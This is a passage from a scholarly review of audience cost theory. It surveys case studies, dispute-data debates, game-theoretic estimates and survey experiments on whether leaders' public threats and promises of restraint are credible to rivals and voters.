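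Khrushchev also had other reasons to retreat. When Gromyko, who was visiting the United States, sent Moscow his assessment on 19 October, he had picked up no hint that the Americans had found the missiles, according to the Cold War International History Project's *Foreign Ministry Documents*. Three days later Khrushchev learned that the Americans knew about them and that the US Navy was about to surround Cuba. He would have learned this even without the broadcast. The JFK Library's *Duck and Cover* reports that the secretary of state gave the Soviet ambassador the text of the speech beforehand, along with a private letter from Kennedy. Televising the speech added an audience of millions of Americans, but there is little sign that Khrushchev thought much about them.

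### Whether history can test the theory

The theory's defenders could already answer with the selection effect, which Kenneth Schultz had stressed in 2001. The comparison with dark matter that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco repeat comes from Schultz's *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* (2012).

Snyder and Borghard think this excuse goes too far. A threat ties a leader's hands only if he risks punishment for backing down, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so historians ought to find some who were punished for it. Fearon's own 1994 model supports them, since some leaders in it bluff, get caught and incur the cost.

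Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, were ambivalent about the theory but thought the historians had tested it badly. If one side foresees the cost and avoids a confrontation, historians have no confrontation to study. Leaders also have reason to keep quiet about their plans, because a public that knew its leader was using it as a bargaining tool might not cooperate. A leader may even exploit public anger by instinct, without putting the idea into words, leaving no record of it in the archives.

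This warning is reasonable for Salisbury or Disraeli but applies less well to Kennedy, who recorded his meetings without telling most of the people in them. His advisers talked freely about elections and political ruin, yet Snyder and Borghard found no attempt to use public opinion to lock the president into a position. The advisers mostly treated public opinion as a problem to manage.

Rivals have less reason than presidents to leave audience costs out of their records. An adviser in Moscow who thought the American public would not let Kennedy back down would have had good reason to tell Khrushchev. If rivals often give way because they have concluded that a democratic leader cannot retreat, their papers should contain such advice. Its absence is stronger evidence against that explanation than a president's silence about his own motives.

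Slantchev found it hard to reconcile Trachtenberg's claim that leaders avoid clear public commitments because these would bind them with his claim that rivals ignore such commitments. If the commitments are binding, rivals should take them seriously, and if rivals are right to ignore them, leaders don't need to be so careful. Slantchev saw no way to hold both views without assuming that rivals are "consistently and persistently dense". But a rival doesn't have to be dense to underestimate pressures inside another country. In Tomz's example, a rival puts a leader's audience cost at 10 when it is really 50. That leader has good reason to avoid a clear public commitment, because he would lose his freedom to retreat and gain no leverage. If rivals often make this mistake, it makes sense to hold both of Trachtenberg's claims.

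Slantchev argued more convincingly that leaders' caution is itself evidence of audience costs, since they would have little reason to word their threats vaguely if nobody at home would hold them to clear ones. But some of the caution may come from fear of provoking the rival or alarming allies, so it doesn't show how large the domestic cost is.

Trachtenberg raised a different objection in the 2014 forum. One could use the theory to argue either that democracies avoid wars, because their threats are believable, or that they get into more of them, because they take firm positions to gain an advantage. The formal models give definite answers only if one already knows how large the audience costs are. Gartzke and Lupu concede that critics may fairly object that the theory is hard to test.

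Case studies so far count against the claim that rivals notice audience costs and give way because of them. Historians can check that claim much more easily than the claim that audience costs prevent confrontations from ever starting, because almost any archive would be consistent with the latter. Statistical work can sometimes test such claims indirectly, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to do by estimating audience costs for 125 countries from the pattern of their disputes.

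### How a threat looks from the other side

Like Khrushchev, Mao Zedong seems to have misread a democracy. Snyder and Borghard cite research on a 1959 Chinese Politburo meeting, which suggests that Mao took criticism of China in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government wanted, rather than as the newspapers' own opinion. A leader who makes this mistake will not see a free press or an angry public as pressure on a foreign government, because he assumes the government is behind both.

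Other autocrats have watched democratic publics closely and concluded that a democracy's threat was weak. In 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw film of a mass antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, the film led Nasser to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Nasser was right that Britain was divided, and Prime Minister Anthony Eden's accountability to the public made his ultimatum less believable.

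Americans may also have paid little attention to whether Soviet threats were public. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using statistical methods to compare Soviet words and actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions affected those assessments more than statements did, and private statements affected them more than public ones. Audience cost theory would suggest that public statements should have more effect than private ones, since a private threat has no audience.

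Katagiri and Min attribute their result to public statements being noisier than private ones, which makes it harder for officials to pick out the signals. A government makes public statements constantly, for many different listeners, while a message handed to an ambassador is usually about one thing. The result comes from one crisis and one autocracy, and American officials may have doubted that Soviet citizens could punish Khrushchev for anything. The result also cannot show how Moscow would have read a comparable American statement.

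Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested the democratic advantage directly in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021). They asked Americans to judge how firm countries would be in a dispute, varying details such as military strength, the stakes and each country's past behaviour. Respondents thought democracies were more likely than autocracies to back down. Takei and colleagues note that the findings largely held for members of the Israeli Knesset, who are closer to the people who make such judgements professionally.

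These respondents may still have believed that democratic leaders face substantial audience costs, because voters would punish a president for breaking his word, but given more weight to the possibility that voters would tire of a war sooner than a dictator would. If foreign governments think the same way, a democracy starts a crisis looking less resolved than a dictatorship, and its audience costs have to make up that difference before they give it any advantage.

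Takei and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether people in the threatened country can see an audience cost at all. They surveyed 1,404 Americans online in October 2025. Every respondent read about a dispute set in 2035 between the United States and "Country A", which objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. They modelled the story on recent Iranian threats against American bases in the Middle East.

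The experiment had four groups of 336 to 366 people. Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship, and its leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force if the Americans did not leave. The experiment also randomized Country A's military strength, motives, stakes and location, so that people would not just picture Iran when they read "dictatorship".

The survey had two stages, because asking whether a threat is believable makes little sense after revealing that it was empty. Respondents first said how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept its base. They then learned that Country A had not attacked, and said whether they thought its people approved of how their leader had handled the situation. This reverses Tomz's design, in which Americans judged their own president.

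Respondents expected an empty threat to be unpopular. Perceived approval of the leader was 28.6 percentage points lower when he had threatened and done nothing than when he had made no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30 for the dictatorship. A threat also made an attack seem more likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Neither difference between the regimes was statistically significant. Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively.

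The survey shows that ordinary people understand audience costs when asked about them, which makes it hard to argue that the idea is too subtle for foreigners. It is weaker evidence about whether governments think of audience costs unprompted, because the questionnaire raises the subject. Khrushchev went wrong by not asking. He could probably have understood that Americans would punish a president for backing down, and Gromyko could have explained it to him.

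Takei and colleagues surveyed the public instead of officials because elite samples are usually too small to detect modest effects, the Knesset results suggest that elites and voters judge resolve in similar ways, and public opinion can influence policy. These are sensible reasons, but the officials who would judge a real threat have intelligence reports, experience of the leader making it and settled views about his country. Takei and colleagues themselves cite Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals.

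A further problem is that the country was invented, and respondents learned only that a dictator or an elected government was in charge. They could not tell whether a politburo might remove the dictator or whether he had already jailed his rivals, which on Weeks's account determines how much a broken threat would hurt him. With so little information, they may have imagined how they would feel themselves. Nomikos reports on Duck of Minerva that Americans disapprove of leaders who back down, whatever country they lead, so respondents who assumed that everyone feels as they do would have predicted about the same drop in approval for both regimes.

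The sample also doesn't rule out a real difference between the two. Based on a calculation from the reported significance test, the true penalty could plausibly be about 7 points larger in the democracy or about 13 points larger in the dictatorship. A gap of 7 points would matter, because Tomz's whole effect was 16 points.

The results on credibility are harder to interpret, because people can learn from a threat what a country wants as well as what its leader has staked on it. Respondents in the no-threat groups had less reason to think that Country A was considering an attack. Some of the 22 to 24 points would therefore probably have appeared even if the leader had nothing to fear at home. The survey did not include a private threat, which would have conveyed the same information without involving a domestic audience. It also measured only expected disapproval. An elected leader's opponents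 can turn disapproval into votes, but a dictator's subjects usually cannot.

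## 2012 to 2018: the record of disputes recounted

If democratic leaders' threats are more believable, rivals should give in to them more often. A long enough list of disputes should show this even without records of what the rivals were thinking. Between 1996 and 2001, several political scientists checked such lists, and each found some advantage for democracies. In 2012, two researchers examined the contents of the lists more closely and concluded that the advantage was an illusion.

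### The early counts

Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart's *An Empirical Test of the Audience Cost Proposition* (1996) counted the phases in each dispute, such as the shift from an argument to a military confrontation. Disputes between two democracies went through fewer phases, as Fearon had suggested. But disputes between democracies may also be shorter because less is at stake in them.

Partell and Palmer used each state's score on a standard scale of democracy as a stand-in for its audience costs. They found that the side with the higher score was less likely to back down. Democracy scores also correlate with wealth, alliances and much else, so this result can't show that audience costs were the reason.

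Schultz's *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999) tested two competing explanations. If elections mainly make leaders afraid of war, rivals should expect a democracy to avoid fighting and should resist its threats more often. Rivals should take those threats more seriously and resist them less often if elections and opposition parties mainly give them information. Schultz found that rivals resisted democracies less. In *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), however, he warned that the selection effect makes the size of audience costs very hard to measure from leaders' actions.

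In *Winners or Losers?* (2001), Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf examined who won international crises between 1918 and 1994 and reported strong evidence that audience costs help democracies prevail. They also found support for the idea that democratic leaders choose conflicts they expect to win. A government that enters only such conflicts will have a good record even if foreigners believe its threats no more than a dictator's.

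### Trawlers and threats

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the standard data sets in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) and found few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind.

The Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, which Weeks and many others used, covers uses of force as well as threats, so a patrol boat's seizure of a foreign trawler or a clash between border guards can count as a dispute. In many such incidents, nobody has made a demand that the target could accept or refuse.

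Downes and Sechser's other objection was that Schultz and Weeks both measured a threat's success by whether the target responded with military action. A government that ignores a threat has not responded militarily, but it has not given in either. A target can also respond militarily and still give in. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft the day before Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. A researcher who looked only for a military response would conclude that Kennedy's threat had failed.

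Together these problems can create a democratic advantage where none exists. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each start 100 disputes, and targets resist half of all genuine threats from either state. If 40 of the democracy's disputes are trawler seizures that nobody resists, targets will resist it 30 times. If only 10 of the autocracy's disputes are trawler seizures, targets will resist it 45 times. The democracy then looks 15 percentage points more credible, although its threats work no better. The same problems could distort Weeks's comparison of autocracies.

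Downes and Sechser used a data set Sechser had built of more than 200 *compellent* threats from 1918 to 2001. A compellent threat is a demand that another state change what it is doing or give something up, backed by a threat of force. They found that targets complied with democracies' threats no more often than with other states' threats.

This is a better test of the theory than the earlier ones because it compares actual threats by whether they worked. But with 200 threats, half of them from democracies, and a success rate of about 40 percent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 13 points in either direction, so the test could miss a true democratic advantage of 10 points.

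The data set also leaves out deterrent threats, which warn a rival not to do something. The example that scholars of audience costs use most, a president's vow to defend an island, is a deterrent threat. Democracies could be better at deterring rivals than at compelling them, since complying with a demand means retreating in public, while a rival that heeds a warning can claim it never meant to attack.

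### Errors in the records

Douglas Gibler, Steven Miller and Erin Little spent five years checking the Militarized Interstate Disputes data against the historical record, and published their analysis in 2016. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, more than a tenth of the total, because they could find no military incident or because another entry already covered the same dispute. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* describes major changes to another 34 percent of the data, affecting dates, outcomes, deaths, the states involved and whether the target responded with force.

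They then reran three published studies, including one on when targets respond with force. The estimates changed substantially, and in some cases the conclusion reversed.

In *Updating the Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), Palmer, D'Orazio and colleagues, the team responsible for the original data, accepted about 76 percent of the proposed deletions and mergers. But they argued that several of the reversals came from how Gibler's team had rerun the studies, and that the corrected data alone seldom changed a conclusion by much.

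In the replication data for *The Importance of Correct Measurement*, Miller, Gibler and Little (2021) replied that their critics had made substantial errors in both of their own reruns and had left more than ten thousand changed values unexamined. A rejoinder, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020), defends those reruns and the finding that the core results of two published studies barely changed.

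The two teams agree that many entries were wrong, so small differences between regimes in the older studies deserve little weight. The results for autocracies are probably more fragile than those for democracies as a whole, because researchers divide autocracies into several types and a few corrected entries can shift the average for a small group. Recoding could change Weeks's ten-point gap between military regimes and democracies, which was already uncertain.

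More accurate records don't solve the problem that Downes and Sechser raised. A data set can list the correct date and countries for the seizure of a trawler, but the seizure still provides no evidence about whether threats work. Newer data have the same limitation, including the set that Gibler and Miller built to correct thousands of errors in existing records (*The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, 2024).

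### Inferring a penalty that nobody paid

Other researchers tried to estimate audience costs from leaders' choices, so they did not need to observe leaders being punished. They built a game in which leaders weigh the penalty for backing down against the alternatives, then found the penalties that made its predictions best fit the record of disputes.

In a simple version, a rival has resisted a threat, and the leader who made it must fight or back down. Suppose leaders' costs of war are spread evenly between 0 and 40. Without audience costs, nearly all of them would back down. If 30 percent fight, the audience cost of backing down must be about 12, because the 30 percent of leaders with war costs below 12 would then prefer to fight. Researchers can therefore estimate the audience cost from the share of leaders who fight, even though those leaders never incur it.

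The answer depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about the costs of war. If they range from 0 to 80, the same record implies a penalty of 24.

In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang (2015) applied this approach to crises between 1919 and 1939. In their game, a state decides whether to challenge a target, the target gives way or resists, and if it resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Because the game includes the decision to challenge, it accounts for leaders who don't challenge because they foresee audience costs.

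Kurizaki and Whang (2015) found audience costs in various kinds of regime, with larger ones in democracies. In highly democratic states, the costs could be large enough to make war preferable to a concession. Targets were also more likely to give way when the challenger faced larger audience costs, the bargaining advantage Fearon's theory predicts.

Kurizaki and Whang assumed that audience costs rise or fall in a straight line with a country's score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic states to 10 for the most democratic. They estimated the slope from the data, so their conclusion that democracies have higher audience costs was not an assumption. But their model gave two states with the same score the same audience costs, even if a politburo could remove one state's leader and nobody could remove the other's. Their estimates also imply that audience costs disappear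 below a score of about −5, so the most closed autocracies have none.

### Estimates country by country

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped that assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries. They used monthly records from 1993 to 2007 for 179 pairs of states that had been in at least one dispute.

In their game, each state chooses every month between peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and an attack. The more hostile of the two choices sets the level of conflict for the next month. A state incurs an audience cost if it drops below the current level while its opponent stays at that level or goes higher. If both drop below it, neither incurs a cost.

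Each state also considers the future, so it is more willing to accept a penalty for backing down this month if it expects a lasting peace afterwards. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco assumed that a benefit one month away is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now, so a benefit a year away is worth only about 28 percent. The game also includes military strength, trade, income and how democratic the two states are, since these affect the value of peace and war for other reasons.

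Democracies had larger audience costs on average than autocracies or regimes in between, but there were many exceptions. Turkmenistan and Belarus had substantial audience costs. Bangladesh, which held elections and scored 6 on the Polity scale for most of the period, had one of the smallest estimates, at 1.9. South Korea's estimate was about the same as North Korea's.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco repeatedly split countries into groups to see which features best predict a country's audience costs. The first split came at a Polity score of −4. The table gives the averages in the game's own units, where larger numbers mean a larger penalty.

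| Group | Examples | Share of countries | Average audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of −4 or above, no rival, directly elected leader | France, Brazil | 21% | 17 |
| Score of −4 or above, no rival, leader not directly elected, free press | Mostly parliamentary democracies | 6% | 17 |
| Score of −4 or above, at least one rival | United States, India, Russia, Iran | 46% | 14 |
| Score below −4, legal rules for removing the leader | China, Vietnam | 15% | 12 |
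| Score of −4 or above, no rival, neither direct election nor free press | Indonesia, Cambodia | 4% | 11 |
| Score below −4, no such rules | Saudi Arabia, Swaziland | 9% | 8 |

In the game, a difference of one unit between two options multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by about 2.7, but nobody can convert these units into the percentage points of approval that Tomz measured. If a state thinks its opponent has a one-in-ten chance of holding firm next month, an audience cost of 14 lowers the state's odds of choosing peace over a crisis-level action by a factor of about 4, if nothing else changes. A cost of 12 lowers them by a factor of about 3.3. The average for the group that includes the United States is therefore not far above the average for the group that includes China.

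The average for China's group warrants particular caution because a country belongs to that group if it has legal provisions for removing its leader. Geddes and colleagues warned that an autocracy's written rules often hide its real ones. The records also end in 2007, five years before Xi Jinping took over the Communist Party.

In separate comparisons, the estimates broadly supported Weeks's account of who can punish an autocrat. Personalist leaders had smaller audience costs than democratic leaders, and civilian regimes with a constrained leader had audience costs at least as large as those of democracies. This helps her argument because Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did not rely on whether the target fought back. However, they used records from the same dispute project, so their estimates are still subject to its other problems.

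Having a foreign rival predicted audience costs better than any feature of a country's politics except its broad position on the Polity scale. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in a country with a rival give their leader more leeway. Another possible explanation is that such countries often move in and out of crises. Each time a country backs down and its opponent does not, large audience costs look less likely, whatever voters think.

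Both model-based studies support a democratic advantage on average, but they barely agree about individual countries. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco calculated what Kurizaki and Whang's method would imply for the newer period, and the correlation with their own estimates was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A government therefore could not use the two studies to rank two particular rivals with any confidence.

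### What larger audience costs would do

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also used their fitted game to estimate what would happen if a country's audience costs rose. The country would stand firm more often in 78 percent of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75 percent. In 81 percent of cases the country would also start more disputes, because it would expect to do well in them. This contradicts the common view that leaders who fear punishment at home are more reluctant to start disputes.

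Opponents would start fewer disputes in 84 percent of cases, and this deterrent effect usually outweighed the other effect. If audience costs rose equally on both sides, 80 percent of pairs would spend more time at peace.

Lebanon and Israel were one exception. Raising Lebanon's audience cost by one unit made peace about 10 percentage points less likely. Both governments would start fewer disputes, but Lebanon would be slower to back out of those that occurred. Over the range of costs considered, these disputes would last three or four months longer.

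All these effects are calculated from the game rather than observed after a real change in a country's audience costs, so they are only as reliable as the game's description of how governments behave.

### Parties and televisions

The average for democracies may hide differences among them, as Weeks thought the average for autocracies did. Potter and Baum argue that voters need an opposition and mass media to hear of a broken threat, and they tested whether states with more of both are more credible.

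They measured opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, which gives large parties more weight than small ones. Two equal parties count as 2, while one party with half the seats and two with a quarter each count as about 2.7. They measured access to the news by the number of televisions per thousand people. They then looked at how often targets fought back in disputes that began between 1965 and 1999.

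Targets fought back less often as television ownership rose in the state threatening them, but only when that state had many parties. Where televisions were scarce, the number of parties made no difference. A state therefore needed both many parties and widespread television, and Potter and Baum conclude that a democracy without them is no more credible than an autocracy.

Potter and Baum's data include the trawler seizures and border clashes that Downes and Sechser objected to. The states with many parties and widespread television ownership were also often wealthy European countries, which may have had unusual kinds of disputes. But Potter and Baum found that leaders of states with many parties and widespread television ownership also had more success with their threats, so the result does not depend only on whether targets fought back.

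The finding suggests that the United States is at a disadvantage in making credible threats, because television ownership is widespread but the effective number of parties is close to 2. It also seems to conflict with Schultz's model, in which a single opposition party is enough. But that party informs foreigners before the threat is tested, whereas Potter and Baum want someone to expose the leader afterwards, and more parties mean more people with a reason to do so.

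They also offer an explanation for the mixed results of earlier research. Suppose targets give way to 55 percent of threats from democracies with a strong opposition and wide access to news, and to 35 percent of threats from other states. If a quarter of democratic threats come from the first group, the overall success rate for democracies is 40 percent. Downes and Sechser's sample would be too small to distinguish that reliably from 35 percent.

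### Why counts and models disagree

Counting successful threats gives a fair comparison only if democracies and autocracies ask for similar things. A leader whose threats are more believable may ask for more. Suppose a dictator demands one island and gets it four times in ten, while an elected leader demands two islands and also succeeds four times in ten. A count of successes shows no democratic advantage, although the elected leader gains twice as much from his threats. Some easy cases will also be missing from the count, because a rival that expects to give way may do so before anyone threatens it.

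The models avoid this problem by including the decision to start a dispute, but the penalty they estimate is less clearly an audience cost. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, a state incurs the penalty for de-escalating before its opponent does, whether or not its leader made a threat. A government might be slow to de-escalate because it fears looking weak to allies, or because its generals think a pause would be dangerous. The game controls for some military reasons of this kind, but the estimated penalty can still include other reasons. Snyder and Borghard wanted evidence that a leader suffers *extra* for breaking his word, which a penalty for any retreat does not provide.

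The models also assume that governments know one another's audience costs. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, a state's only private information is a set of temporary influences on its choice each month, so when its audience costs rise, its opponent knows at once and adjusts. Trachtenberg and other historians doubted that opponents do this, so the finding that opponents would back down more often cannot rebut their objection. If rivals often misjudge one another, as Khrushchev misjudged Kennedy, democratic leaders could face the larger penalties that Kurizaki and Whang estimated and still get their way no more often than dictators, as Downes and Sechser found.

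## 2014 to 2025: whether promises of restraint carry audience costs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns threats. Governments also promise restraint, for example by pledging to stay out of a war or leave a rival alone, and citizens may react differently when a leader breaks such a promise. A president who drops a threat has gone back on his word and usually also let the rival keep what was in dispute, whereas one who breaks a promise of restraint may have gained something his voters are glad to have.

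Suppose the stronger government in the fishing dispute promises to keep its new patrol boats on its own side of the line, then sends them across and seizes the whole fishing ground. Voters' dislike of the broken promise lowers the prime minister's approval by 12 points, but the extra fish and the show of strength raise it by 15, a net gain of 3. If he had instead threatened to seize the ground and then backed down, he would have lost the same 12 points with nothing to offset them. The same dislike of broken promises can therefore be enough to make a leader carry out a threat but not enough to make him keep an assurance.

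Broken promises of restraint are also easier to hide. Everyone can see a rival defy a threat, but a government can build a forbidden missile or AI system in a closed building. Foreigners may also expect the public to react differently to a broken promise of restraint than to an empty threat. The Americans whom Takei and colleagues surveyed expected a foreign public to disapprove of an empty threat, but that is little evidence of whether they would expect it to disapprove of breaking a promise when doing so benefits the country.

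### Agreements about trade

In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked whether people object to a broken international agreement or just to the policy that breaks it. In his survey experiment, Americans read about a leader's decision on trade barriers. He varied the decision and whether an agreement was at stake, then compared people who had firm opinions on trade with those who did not.

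The reaction to the broken agreement came mainly from people without a strong view on trade. Those who wanted protection from imports tended to accept the barriers even if the barriers broke an agreement, and those who opposed protection disliked them anyway.

Suppose 60 percent of voters have firm opinions on a policy and ignore the agreement, while a violation lowers the leader's approval by 15 points among the other 40 percent. His overall approval then falls by 6 points. The loss may matter even less at an election, because people who feel strongly about trade are the most likely to vote or lobby on it. Casler and Clark's respondents behaved similarly when they welcomed a president's retreat from tariffs they disliked.

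Chaudoin's result suggests that an agreement should bind a leader best on subjects about which most people have no firm opinion. But newspapers seldom cover many of these subjects, so few people would notice a violation.

### Promising to stay out, then going in

Jack Levy and his co-authors open *Backing Out Or Backing In?* with Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In late April, after the South had attacked Fort Sumter, he still wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia. By the end of June he was meeting his war council to authorize an attack there. Woodrow Wilson similarly campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War, then took the country into it.

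Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 to test whether Americans punish a president for promising to stay out of a conflict and then intervening, which political scientists call backing in. Participants read Tomz's story of a country invading its neighbour. The president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he then either sent troops or did not. In some versions where he changed course, he said that new information had shown where American interests lay and that military experts agreed.

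| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops and sent them | 53% |
| Threatened to send troops, then stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action. Among those who stayed out, the one who had made a threat was 22 points less popular. Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised not to was 12 points less popular, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 19. The 12-point gap could overstate how much people mind a broken promise of restraint, because it may include some credit the other president earned for carrying out his threat.

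A leader who has already spoken, though, can only choose what to do next. In this survey, a president who promised to stay out is 10 points more popular if he keeps his word than if he breaks it, while one who made a threat is 24 points more popular if he fights than if he backs down. His public statement therefore changes which choice is more popular. A promise of restraint gives him a reason to keep it, but a weaker one than a threat does.

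An excuse removes both reasons for disapproval. A president who cites new information when he breaks a promise to stay out is as popular as one who keeps the promise. If he cites new information when he backs down from a threat, he is 12 points more popular than if he had carried it out.

The respondents' other answers help explain why they were more lenient about a broken promise to stay out. After an empty threat, the share who called the president incompetent rose by more than 30 points, as did the share who thought he had hurt America's reputation. After he broke a promise to stay out, the share who called him incompetent rose by only 8 points, and the share who thought he had hurt the country's reputation barely rose. But the share who expected other countries to disbelieve American promises in future rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. So respondents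 noticed that the president had broken his word, but few thought it made him look weak or foolish.

Respondents may also have given the president the benefit of the doubt. Even when the story mentioned no new information, they were 8 points more likely to think he had received some if he backed in than if he backed out. Levy and colleagues also suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", so sending troops later would not clearly break a promise. Breaking a more specific pledge, with a date or a condition, might bring a larger penalty.

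The experiment is an imperfect guide to assurances between rivals. The president was speaking at least as much to Americans as to the invader, and he broke his promise in order to help a country under attack. Respondents might have judged him differently if he had promised not to attack a rival and then attacked it.

Kai Quek reported a similar penalty for leaders who break a commitment to peace in *Type II Audience Costs* (2017). Quek calls this penalty a Type II cost, as opposed to the Type I cost of dropping a threat. But when Takei and Paolino repeated Levy's experiment in July and August 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, they found a penalty only for backing out of a threat. Respondents were no less supportive of a president who went to war after promising not to than of one who acted consistently.

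Takei and Paolino conclude that scholars may have overstated the importance of consistency, or that people care about it only at certain times or in certain situations. The summer of 2021 was unusual because the United States was leaving Afghanistan and the Taliban took Kabul that August. These events could have moved opinion either way. Americans tired of war might have been angrier than usual at a president who started one, while those upset by the withdrawal might have welcomed firmness.

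Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. If the true penalty is 5 points, which is within Levy and colleagues' range of uncertainty, an experiment with groups the size of theirs would fail to detect it about three times in four. The two studies are compatible with a small penalty but hard to reconcile with one as large and dependable as the penalty for an empty threat.

Less is known about citizens of autocracies. The Chinese respondents who punished their government for breaking a peacekeeping promise were reacting to too little action, not too much. Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* outlines an experiment that also covers too much action. Chinese respondents read about territorial disputes in which the government either fails to carry out a threat or escalates after pledging restraint. The government can excuse the escalation by blaming foreign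 entanglement or a betrayal of trust by the other side, two themes common in Chinese diplomacy. The conference abstract predicts disapproval of both kinds of inconsistency but gives no results.

The second excuse could be especially useful to a government that wants to break an assurance. Such a government can usually point to something the rival has done, so it doesn't need to find new intelligence.

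### Whether other states stop believing

Even if voters forgive a leader for breaking an assurance to a rival, foreigners may not. The government's reputation abroad can suffer, and fear of that might lead it to keep its assurances when public opinion at home would not.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a poor reputation for restraint helps explain why American coercion so often fails. They cite Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's review of 15 prominent attempts, which found no complete success. American threats should have been believable, given the country's military power and its record of using it. But power makes an assurance harder to believe, because a state that can easily force one concession can easily force more later.

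In the 1990s, the Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq could go from 20 percent compliance to 70 percent and see no progress from the other side, and that the Americans might attack whether it complied or not. Robert Jervis similarly criticized the George W. Bush administration for refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. According to Thomas Christensen, Mao Zedong did not believe American promises of restraint in 1950 once American forces had crossed into North Korea.

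Before Muammar Qaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. Eight years later, the United States joined a military intervention against him. Cebul and colleagues count 2003 as a success but note that Washington arguably broke its word in 2011. Governments weighing similar offers since then have had both outcomes to consider.

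Todd Sechser suggests that weak states also defy strong ones because they want to look tough enough to discourage further demands. Cebul and colleagues think the explanation can be simpler. A weak state that expects more demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in, so it may as well keep what it has.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* treats the difficulty of giving assurances of restraint as a commitment problem. Moving bombers closer makes an attack more believable, but may also persuade the target that it will be attacked even if it complies.

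To test their argument, Cebul and colleagues had a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a hypothetical confrontation with China, set in China's dispute with Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. China demanded a concession and promised restraint if the United States agreed. The researchers varied China's military power and whether it had shown restraint after getting its way in an earlier dispute. Respondents then judged whether China would later contest the American military presence even if the United States accepted the demand.

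In the estimates that Cebul and colleagues published with their article, a record of restraint made China's assurance more believable by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while greater Chinese power made it less believable by 0.2 to 0.3 points. A powerful state could therefore roughly offset the effect of its power by behaving well. Both effects are modest, though, and the version of China with a bad record had behaved more aggressively as well as broken its word, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression.

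In a May 2024 survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up could count as a departure from an earlier commitment, either China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's post-war military restraint. Since the build-up was the same with or without this reminder, any difference in trust should come from the reminder about the promise.

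The reminder cut the share of people who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, which was just short of statistical significance, although a finer four-point scale showed a small, significant drop. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant.

One explanation is that people excuse their friends. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found something similar in Afghanistan, where civilians harmed by foreign troops became much less supportive of them, while those harmed by the Taliban hardly changed their view of it. Americans may also have welcomed a stronger Japanese military as useful to the United States. The experiment included only one rival and one ally, so it is difficult to tell these explanations apart or to rule out some other difference between China and Japan.

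The result is mildly encouraging for assurances between rivals. The audience that received a promise is the most ready to punish a government for breaking it, so a government has something to lose by breaking its promise if it wants its rival to believe it again.

However, the loss may matter little in practice. The same respondents said whether they supported the country's change of policy, whether the United States should work with its government, and how much they trusted its government and its citizens. With four questions about each of two countries, the reminder had a clear effect in only three of eight comparisons. It lowered trust in both governments and support for Japan's new policy, but it had no clear effect on willingness to work with either country. People seem able to distrust a government's word and still want to work with it. China did not lose more than Japan on these measures.

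If two states both need a fishery to survive, one could sensibly keep negotiating with the other after catching it cheating, but insist on inspections. The cheat would then have to accept tougher terms because of its bad reputation. Virginia Page Fortna's research on ceasefires suggests that such terms help. She found that stronger agreements, with provisions such as demilitarized zones and monitoring, tended to last longer. She also argues that a formal ceasefire raises the international cost of breaking it, but she did not test this separately from the practical effect of keeping armies apart.

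### The record of alliances

Alliance treaties provide a long record of states keeping and breaking their word. Most promise help instead of restraint, so they are closer to threats in that a state usually breaks them by doing too little. They are still useful here because researchers have used them to compare the reliability of democracies and autocracies directly.

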